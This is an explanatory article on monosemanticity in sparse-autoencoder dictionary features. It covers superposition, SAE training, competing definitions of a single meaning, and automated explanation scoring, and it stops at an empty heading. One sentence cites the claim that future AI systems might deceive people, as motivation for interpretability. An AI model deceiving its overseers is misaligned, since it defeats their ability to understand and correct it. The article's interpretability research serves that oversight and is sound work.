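# Monosemanticity in Learned Dictionary Features: Meaning, Measurement and Redundancy

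## Neurons, features and sparse dictionaries

Monosemanticity is the property of representing only one concept. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying its internal parts, researchers apply the term to the units into which they divide the network's activity. Since 2023 those units have often been the "features" of a sparse dictionary, a long list of directions that an algorithm learns from the network's activity, with only a few in use on any one input. A feature that fires only on text in Arabic script is monosemantic. The same dictionary may contain five more such features, so that six monosemantic features represent one concept. A dictionary can therefore have one meaning per feature without having one feature per meaning, and the reverse is also possible.

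### Neurons and their meanings

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of its computation takes place in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network and passes it through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The activations of all the neurons in a block on one token form an activation vector, so a block of 512 neurons yields a point in a 512-dimensional space for each token.

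A concept is a property of the input that a person could recognise and name, such as "text in Arabic script". Some neurons respond to a single concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons, built at the AI company Anthropic. One of the model's neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. In an older example, from the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

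Researchers want each unit to have one meaning partly because a network has too many possible activity patterns to examine one by one. Even if each of 512 neurons could only be on or off, there would be 2^512 patterns. If the activity divides into parts that each mean the same thing whatever the other parts are doing, a few hundred or a few thousand descriptions cover everything. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this property decomposability and rank it above every other property they want from a representation. Single-meaning units would also let an engineer monitor one unit as a warning sign, or change the model's behaviour by altering one value. An alarm on the Korean-text neuron, by contrast, would also go off for footnotes. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*,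 link this work to safety, arguing that AI systems already make decisions for reasons nobody understands and that future ones might deceive people.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This explanation assumes that each concept has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength.

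The literature uses "feature" both for a property of the input and for a learned unit of a dictionary. It is better to call the property a concept and the learned unit a feature, and to test by experiment whether the two match. Defining concepts as properties that people can name leaves out any that a network may represent but no one can yet name. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a chemical structure that the protein-folding system AlphaFold might have discovered.

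A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Any further direction must overlap with some of the others, and reading off one concept then picks up a little of its neighbours, an effect known as interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. Three concepts A, B and C share a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120° to each other. The overlap (dot product) between any two of them is −1/2. To read a concept, one takes the dot product of the activation vector with that concept's direction and applies a ReLU:

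| Concepts present, each at strength 1 | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. When two are present, each is read at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the result is the same as for an empty input. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely coincide. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 99% of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one. If each is present on half of all inputs, that share drops to 43% and the scheme is nearly useless. The example also shows how polysemantic neurons arise. If the two axes of the plane are neurons and A lies along the first, that neuron's value is 1 for A and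 −1/2 for either B or C, so it does not represent a single concept.

Larger spaces can fit more directions with little overlap. A bound from Shi and colleagues on the total squared overlap of unit directions implies that 4,096 directions can share 512 dimensions with a typical overlap of only about 0.04. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension.

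Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five input properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These are toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition, since rotating perpendicular directions away from the neuron axes is enough to produce one.

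### The sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list from the vectors, a problem called dictionary learning. Even if the list is known, each direction has an unknown strength, and there are more of these strengths than numbers in the vector. The problem is solvable only because most of the strengths are zero, and even then an exact solution is computationally intractable in general.

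Bricken and colleagues, and Cunningham and colleagues in parallel, chose an approximation that takes little compute, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger methods because it can handle billions of training examples and because it resembles an MLP layer. Given that resemblance, it should recover about as much as the model's own layers could, whereas a more powerful search might find structure that the model cannot use.

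For an activation vector x, the SAE first computes the activations f of its features:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here b_d is a learned offset, W_e is a matrix with one row per feature, and b_e holds one learned constant per feature. Row i of W_e is the encoder direction of feature i. The feature fires when x, after subtraction of the offset, points far enough along that direction for the sum with its constant to be positive. The SAE then rebuilds the vector:

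x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i d_i

The vector d_i is the decoder direction of feature i, the thing it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the activations, with λ chosen by the researcher. Suppose only feature i is active, and x − b_d lies exactly along d_i with length a. The loss is then (a − f_i)² + λf_i, which is smallest at f_i = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty therefore produces sparsity by setting weak activations to zero, but it also makes the remaining activations somewhat too small.

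The decoder directions must have length 1. Otherwise training could double d_i and halve f_i, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty without making anything sparser.

This loss rewards a short and accurate description of the activation vector and has no term for concepts. The hope is that the shortest descriptions use units with one meaning each. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality, comparable to test loss elsewhere in machine learning, but did not find one. A measure of total information did not track how interpretable the features seemed. They instead relied on reading features by hand, together with reconstruction error, firing rates and toy problems with known answers.

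A later variant, TopK, drops the L1 penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which fixes sparsity by construction, whereas an L1 penalty encourages it indirectly (*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, 2025). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared TopK with other activation functions on GPT-4, with 128 features active per token. At the same squared error, replacing the original activations with TopK reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than using reconstructions from the other methods.

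### Two directions for each feature

The equations allow a feature's encoder and decoder directions to differ. Cunningham and colleagues made them the same, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. This also halved memory use. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of the model adds its output, but some loss on MLP activations.

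Bricken and colleagues let each feature's encoder and decoder directions differ, and found that training made them differ in a useful way. Consider two features with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose overlap is 0.8. If the encoder directions were the same as these, an input lying purely along the first would give the second feature a false reading of 0.8. An encoder direction of (0, 1.67) for the second feature gives 0 on that input and 1 on an input along its own decoder direction. Its cosine similarity with that decoder direction (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) is only 0.6. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whom Bricken and colleagues invited to comment, trained an SAE on another one-layer model and measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, close to the value in this example. Two features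 can therefore have nearly the same decoder direction but fire on different inputs, and comparing decoder directions alone will miss the difference.

Neither direction usually lines up with a single neuron. In Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, the decoder direction of one feature for Arabic script has sizeable components on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity is most correlated with the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

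### Width, L0 and dead features

The width of a dictionary is the number of features in it. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same 512 neurons with widths from 512 to 131,072, and focused on one of 4,096. L0 is the number of features active on one input, usually reported as an average. Under an L1 penalty, raising λ lowers L0 and worsens the reconstruction. Under TopK, the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. Width and L0 are separate choices. The weather-model study varied them independently, with widths from 2,048 to 16,384 and L0 from 16 to 256.

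A dictionary's width overstates how many working features it has, because some features stop firing during training. The threshold for calling these features dead varies. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a feature as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues waited for 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million tokens at their batch size. They then pointed each dead feature at an input that the dictionary was reconstructing poorly and continued training. TopK dictionaries often use an extra loss term that keeps adjusting dead features, and in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* this left almost none dead. In the weather model, the sparsest dictionaries took much longer to recover from dead features, and some never did. Other features still fire, but very rarely. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features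 that fired on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none of the features in such clusters were interpretable.

### The return to neurons

Researchers argued for dictionaries because neurons were hard to interpret, and early comparisons found that features were easier. In late 2026, several researchers reopened the question of whether neurons are hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on what counts as "one thing". In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of a related model,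 and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token when each was held to the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. The results also cover only MLP neurons. In the residual stream, rotating all the coordinates and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to mean anything. Dictionaries are therefore still useful there even if the case for neurons holds up.

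Part of the disagreement is over whether to judge a neuron's meaning by its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron has two unrelated meanings, but in both cases its output pushes the model towards the same word, "John". Judging neurons by their outputs, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

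## What it means for a feature to have one meaning

Whether the "John" neuron has one meaning or two depends on the definition of "monosemantic". Researchers use at least four definitions, which apply to both neurons and dictionary features, and the same unit can be monosemantic under one but not another.

### Firing on one concept only

On the simplest definition, a unit is monosemantic if all the inputs that activate it share a concept. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) states this formally, using a predefined list of concepts to group inputs so that every input belongs to exactly one group. A neuron is monosemantic if only inputs from a single group activate it.

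Taken literally, the formula beside this definition requires the neuron to fire on every input in the group, which is a different condition. A neuron that fired on all inputs would satisfy the formula for every concept but wouldn't meet the definition for any of them. The two conditions are easy to confuse because a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts requires both, but only the definition limits how many meanings a neuron has.

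Concepts overlap in real text. A single token can be in Arabic script, be a definite article and come from a football report. This overlap makes the definition too easy to satisfy, because everything that activates a language model's features is text. The list of concepts therefore has to exclude very broad ones, but the definition provides no cut-off. The definition is also too strict, because one stray activation in a million would disqualify a feature. Researchers who study real models therefore use the proportion of a feature's activations that fit a concept.

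### Specificity and sensitivity

For a feature f and a concept C, the two proportions are:

Specificity = P(C is present | f fires)

Sensitivity = P(f fires | C is present)

Elsewhere in machine learning, these are called precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" means the share of people without a condition who test negative, and for rare concepts the difference between the two meanings is large. Suppose a feature fires on every token of a concept that makes up 0.13% of text, and also on 1% of all other tokens. Its specificity is 99% in the medical sense, but in the sense used here it is 0.13/(0.13 + 1.00), or about 12%, so almost nine in ten firings are on something else.

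A feature can be highly sensitive to a concept and still have more than one meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that a feature "detects" a concept if it covers all of it, and "separates" the concept if it also excludes everything else. One feature can detect many concepts at once. A feature that fires on a tenth of all Korean text and on nothing else has one meaning, even though its sensitivity is only 10%.

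### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues examined both properties in an Arabic script feature labelled A/1/3450. As a proxy for whether a token was Arabic, they scored how much more likely its string is in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. Arabic is convenient because its characters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires.

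The 81% averages over weak and strong activations. Only 25% of the tokens are Arabic when the feature is barely active, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5. Strong activations have larger effects on the model's predictions, and most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text, so the weak activations matter less, even though there are many of them. To explain the weak activations on other text, Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature whose direction is slightly off the ideal one would behave inconsistently at low activations, and they accept that some polysemanticity may also be present at those levels.

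A/1/3450 also misses some Arabic, but the gaps are systematic and other features fill them. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the". Another feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. The model's tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second, and A/1/3399 fires on the first.

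Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy was 0.74. Correlation depends on both specificity and sensitivity, so it cannot show which of them is low. For two rare binary signals, it is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so a specificity of 0.81 would imply a sensitivity of about 0.68. This is only a rough estimate because the feature's activation is graded.

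Bricken and colleagues put specificity first because a feature that fires only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in the usual way. A/1/3450 misses "al-", so anyone using this feature alone to find Arabic text would overlook some of it, but the omission doesn't give the feature a second meaning.

Both proportions also depend on how well the proxy captures the concept. For a feature that fires on DNA sequences, the proxy accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it counted an error when the feature fired on sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT". The feature was right in all but two of the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues displayed. For base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, the proxy was too broad. It also matched hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The correlation between the proxy and the base64 feature was just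 0.38, which Bricken and colleagues attribute mostly to the proxy.

### The ratio used in toy models

Researchers who generate their own data know the full list of concepts. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on synthetic inputs built from 512 known concepts. To score a neuron, they presented each concept j alone at strength 1 and recorded the neuron's activation, h_j. The score is the response to the strongest concept divided by the sum of the responses to all of them:

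r = max_j h_j / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h_j))

The constant δ is 10⁻¹⁰ and only prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999.

This standard is demanding, because a neuron passes only if its responses to all the other concepts add up to no more than about a thousandth of its strongest response. A neuron with an activation of 1 for one concept and 0.01 for another scores 1/1.01, or 0.990, and fails. A neuron with an activation of 1 for one concept and 0.0001 for each of the other 511 also fails, with a score of 1/1.0511, or 0.951. Jermyn and colleagues call the exact threshold arbitrary, but a fixed one lets them study trends, and many of their neurons score almost exactly 1.

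In one trained network, 503 of the 512 concepts had a single neuron above the threshold and five had two. The other four had neurons scoring between 0.9 and 0.999. The ratio is calculated separately for each neuron, so two neurons above the threshold for the same concept both count as monosemantic, even if they duplicate each other.

The ratio and specificity can disagree sharply, because only specificity depends on how common each concept is. Suppose a feature responds to two concepts, A and B, that never occur together, and counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero:

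| Response to A | Response to B | Share of inputs with A | Share of inputs with B | Ratio | Specificity for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.95 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 99.9% |

In the upper row, the feature responds mostly to A, but a faint response to a common concept sharply lowers its specificity. In the lower row, the feature responds equally to two concepts, but B is so rare in the data that it barely affects the specificity. The same feature would prove polysemantic on inputs full of B. Specificity therefore depends on the dataset as well as the feature. The ratio avoids this problem, but measuring it requires inputs that contain one concept at a time, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

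### One effect, whatever the cause

A unit can also count as monosemantic if it has one effect on the rest of the model, whatever makes it fire. By this definition, the "John" neuron has one meaning. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, effects are easy to work out because each active feature raises or lowers the score of every next token almost in proportion to its activation. The Arabic-script feature raises the scores of Arabic characters. In the examples they show, setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE isn't trained on these effects, so their agreement with the inputs that activate the feature is independent evidence that the feature's meaning is "Arabic script".

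Judging a feature by its effects still requires deciding what counts as one effect. Bricken and colleagues compared two features from separately trained models. Both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both predict the full stop that follows. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their effects across the whole vocabulary correlate negatively. The full stop is the only token that either feature raises strongly, and the rest is noise, so the features have the same effect only if one ignores the small effects. The "John" neuron raises a similar problem, since it adds a single token that stands for a piece of software in one prompt and a person in the other.

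Defining a unit's meaning by what makes it fire is more useful for monitoring, since an alarm on the "John" neuron would go off for both prompts. Defining it by the unit's effect is more useful for changing the model's behaviour. According to Bricken and colleagues, a good dictionary lets people describe both when each feature fires and what it does, and the two descriptions are consistent.

### Three hard cases

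A/neurons/489 responds to a mix of non-English languages, and it is the neuron most correlated with both the Arabic-script feature and a Hebrew feature. It looks monosemantic if the list of concepts includes "text in a language other than English", which anyone can recognise as a concept, but it is polysemantic if the list has a separate entry for each language. With that second list, if the neuron responded equally to ten languages, its ratio would be 0.1.

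Specificity cannot settle the matter, because broadening a concept never lowers specificity. Every token of Korean is also a token of non-English text, so a feature is always at least as specific to "non-English" as to "Korean". We therefore also need sensitivity to judge the broader label. "Non-English" describes the neuron well if it fires on nearly all non-English text, but if it fires on Korean and Russian and not on Greek or Finnish, it is responding to a list of particular languages that the label obscures.

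The neuron's effects offer some evidence that it stands for a list of languages rather than the single category "non-English". Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian and Korean, while its effect on Arabic tokens is only slightly positive overall and sometimes negative. A neuron that stood for "non-English" would presumably affect tokens in these languages more evenly. Bricken and colleagues read the neuron as a case of superposition, and note that languages suit superposition because they almost never occur together.

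A/0/341, a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, presents a different difficulty. If a list contains "the" and "mathematical text" as separate entries, and the feature needs both, neither entry alone activates it. The toy-model ratio is then zero, the same as for a neuron that never fires. Adding "'the' in mathematical text" to the list raises the ratio to 1, though the feature has not changed.

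That description isn't quite right either, since A/0/341 also fires on words such as "special" and "this". Like "the", these words come before noun phrases, and the feature's effect is to predict the rest of a mathematical noun phrase, with words such as "denominator". They are therefore exceptions if the feature is described as a detector of "the", but not if it is described as a predictor of mathematical noun phrases. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found separate features for "the" in machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitational physics, and by that finer division A/0/341 is a mixture.

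Nobody can dispute when a token is present, but a feature that fires on one token in every context can still have several meanings, because many words do. A feature for the word "bank" fires whether the word refers to a lender or a riverside, so it has one meaning if we count words and two if we count word senses.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied how much apparent polysemanticity comes from such words. They took 407 words with at least two senses and compared which MLP neurons were active on pairs of sentences. In all nine models they tested, the same word in two senses produced more similar activity than two different words with the same sense. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. In SAEs for two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18–36% of the features active on these words were "sense-blind", depending on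 the layer and model. A feature counted as sense-blind if its average activation on the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. Quadrupling the width of the GPT-2 dictionary made almost no difference.

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that such features are monosemantic for a word form and not for a concept, but their own example doesn't fit that description. The feature they single out is sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it isn't specific to any one word. Sense-blindness means only that a feature fails to distinguish two senses of a word, and a feature that fires on so many inputs can easily meet that condition. The 18–36% therefore includes some features that are not monosemantic on any of the definitions.

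A feature that responds to only one token may still reveal little about the model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. The dictionary still contained many single-token features, for tokens such as "span" and "file". These features could be specific, but they reflected the input text rather than anything the model had learned to do with it.

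### When a broad concept becomes a list

A neuron that responds to both sports cars and vans isn't called polysemantic, because "car" is a broad concept whose members have a lot in common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three neurons at the other extreme, which Dreyer and colleagues studied in the image classifier ResNet50 in 2024. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, one to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and one to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clock faces and combination locks are both dials with marks around the edge, so "dial" might cover both, but the birds are harder to fit under that concept.

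Views on whether a neuron has one meaning can change, as the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1 shows. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the older view that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature that would explain the neuron's response. Cammarata now argues that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same report quotes a sceptic, Chris Potts of Stanford University, who regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

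Experiments can test this dispute. If the neuron detects a V shape, it should respond to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and stop responding to cats and cars when the V is hidden. The description "cat faces or car fronts" implies neither result. Checking predictions about new cases is therefore a workable way to tell a concept from a list, and it guards against descriptions that people find only because they went looking for a link. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* argues that many seemingly mixed neurons stand for a single abstract idea, and that specific things may be combinations of such ideas, as "klezmer" might combine "traditional music", "Jewish" and something like "clarinet". That may well be true of many neurons, but a sufficiently abstract idea can be made to fit almost any set of examples, so each proposed idea has to pass the same test.

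Cammarata offers another criterion, based on why different inputs came to activate the same neuron. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last inputs share no obvious property. The neuron fails the simplest definition of monosemanticity, although its meanings are not an arbitrary mixture. Its history explains why it detects these inputs but doesn't make them one concept, since a long enough chain of sensible steps could connect almost anything. The history also makes little difference to someone using the neuron as a detector, because it will still activate for both "iy" and "do it yourself".

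### Is the notion arbitrary?

All four definitions need a list of concepts or effects, and the list fixes a level of detail. Without that restriction, every feature would count as monosemantic. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept simply as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a feature are themselves a concept. They conclude that polysemanticity is "relative to the human vocabulary". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes mixed neurons as responding to concepts that appear unrelated from a human perspective. On that view, some features that seem to respond to several concepts may respond to a single concept for which people have no word.

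Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a feature is called monosemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. This doesn't make the label arbitrary, because once researchers have fixed the list of concepts, the model's behaviour determines which features qualify. Even a description chosen to make a feature qualify can fail.

Zhang and colleagues searched 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter of the alphabet, they looked for the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only about 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests the concept "b near the start". They tested a rule for this feature using the F1 score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the rule predicts when the feature fires. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens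 but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. So "b near the start" describes the feature better than "begins with b", but still not accurately.

Some judgments about whether a unit has one meaning also hold for every reasonable list of concepts. A unit that responds to both Korean text and academic citations fails on any such list, because no ordinary concept covers both while excluding most other text. The Arabic-script feature is highly specific at strong activations whether the list contains scripts or only broader categories such as "non-English text". The choice of list matters most for units between these extremes, such as the non-English neuron. Even for those units, researchers can compare two dictionaries fairly by using the same list for both.

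The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is to base the level of detail on how the model processes its inputs. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later neurons use its output, then group the neuron's firings by the role it plays in each. There is reason to count Korean and Russian as one case if the rest of the model handles them in the same way whenever the neuron fires, and as two if it doesn't. This method relies much less on people's intuitions about which topics belong together. Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons in the model they studied have either one role or one that is far more important than the others, but that some are "genuinely polysemantic". A researcher still has to choose how similar two roles must be to count as one, but that choice now concerns measured differences in what the model does.

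## Testing a feature by how well an explanation predicts it

Tracing how a model uses each firing of a feature is slow, and a large dictionary can have millions of features, so most researchers use a quicker test. A person or a language model reads text on which the feature fires and writes a short explanation, such as "text in Arabic script". The researchers then check whether the explanation predicts when the feature fires on other text. A feature that responds to many unrelated things should score badly, because no short explanation will predict it. A good score is harder to interpret, because an explanation can accurately predict a feature that has more than one meaning.

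### Rating by hand

To compare features with neurons, Bricken and colleagues had a coauthor, Adam Jermyn, rate both without knowing which were which. The rubric scored confidence in the explanation, how well the unit's activations and its effects on the next token fitted it, and specificity.

Earlier studies, including some by Bricken and colleagues, had concentrated on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which can hide a second meaning. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on Korean text but never exceeds 4 on academic citations. Anyone who reads only its strongest activations will think it responds just to Korean. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly across them. Jermyn rated separately how well each interval fit the explanation for the whole unit.

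The 412 rated intervals came from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues regarded a score above 8 as "quite interpretable", while 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the unit. The gap is wide, but it rests on the judgment of a single rater who was also an author. The analysis left out 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 features, which never fired or fired on fewer than one example in a million. Strong activations fitted the explanations better than weak ones, as they did for the Arabic-script feature, so testing only strong activations would have made the features look better than they are.

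### Predicting activations on new text

People cannot rate millions of features by hand, so in 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automated version called simulation. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes it, GPT-4 read the five excerpts on which a neuron was most active, with each token's activation converted to a whole number from 0 to 10, and wrote an explanation. Using only that explanation, it then predicted the activation for every token in new text on the same scale. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL had explanations that scored 0.8 or more.

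Bricken and colleagues adapted the method, using Anthropic's model Claude to write the explanations and make the predictions. For each feature, Claude predicted activations on 60 examples of nine tokens each. Half the examples spanned the feature's activation intervals, because a purely random sample would contain very few firings. Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

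In a further test, Claude used the same explanation to judge whether the feature makes a given token more likely to come next. Half the tokens were among those the feature promotes most, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude had written the explanations from the inputs alone, so even a perfect description of the inputs could have failed this test.

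Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scoring model has to predict a value for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that most of this computation is unnecessary. A typical SAE feature is off almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all. In their method, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of a feature from 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the feature fired. A scoring model then used the explanation to answer yes-or-no questions. In detection, the question is whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the question is whether those tokens activate the feature.

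To see which scores agree with people, Paulo and colleagues had human raters judge 81 explanations against about 700 passages:

| Test | What the scoring model predicts | Cost for 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation on every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the feature fires in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |

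The costs are for Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, and the simulation figure is for the cheaper of two versions. A still cheaper method, which compares numerical representations of the explanation and the passages, costs about $50, but its scores correlate at only 0.32 with the human ratings.

Detection and fuzzing can give the same explanation different scores. If the feature for "the" in mathematical prose were explained only as "the word 'the'", the scoring model would do well at fuzzing because it would recognise correctly marked tokens. It would do badly at detection because most passages on any subject contain "the". Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test for this reason.

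The result also depends on which examples the explaining model sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the strongest activations, its explanations were concise and rarely fitted passages where the feature did not fire, but they missed many weaker activations. Explanations based on the whole range covered more activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues scored the explanations for each feature on 100 passages where it fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it did not. Testing only on strong activations would have made the narrow explanations look better.

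Simulation scoring can also miss the opposite error, an explanation that is too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scores well in simulation. The mistake shows up only on text that uses "stop" in some other phrase, and a small sample may contain none.

A feature with a low score can still have a single meaning. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. It has no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score was 0.6. To test such features by their effects, they intervene on the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more probability a scoring model assigns to the explanation given the altered text than given ordinary output. Features with low fuzzing scores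 did slightly better on this test than features with high ones. Scores based on explanations of inputs therefore underrate features whose single meaning lies in what they do, like the "John" neuron.

### How a second meaning goes unnoticed

Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If a researcher tests an explanation on 100 random tokens, there is a 99% chance that the feature fires on none of them. In that case, a judge given the explanation "mentions of Socrates" will answer "does not fire" every time and get a perfect score. A judge given almost any other explanation of a rare feature would get the same score, even if the explanation were completely wrong.

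Detection and fuzzing avoid this by including passages on which the feature fires, but missing the second meaning can still lower the score only slightly. Suppose 80% of the feature's firings are on Socrates and 20% on Los Angeles, and the test has 50 activating passages and 50 others. A judge who knows only about Socrates gets 90 of the 100 right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.90 for an ordinary trained SAE in a test of this design. Some of the shortfall from 1 is surely the judge's own error, but a feature with that score could have a second meaning behind a fifth of its firings.

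The explanation can also list both meanings, as in "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles", which would predict the feature almost perfectly. Zhang and Wang point out that a feature with five unrelated meanings can score as well as a feature with one, provided the explanation names all five. The models that write explanations do produce such lists. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) prints a random sample of explanations, one of which covers both the word "security" and "oz", the abbreviation for ounces.

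### Ranking three examples

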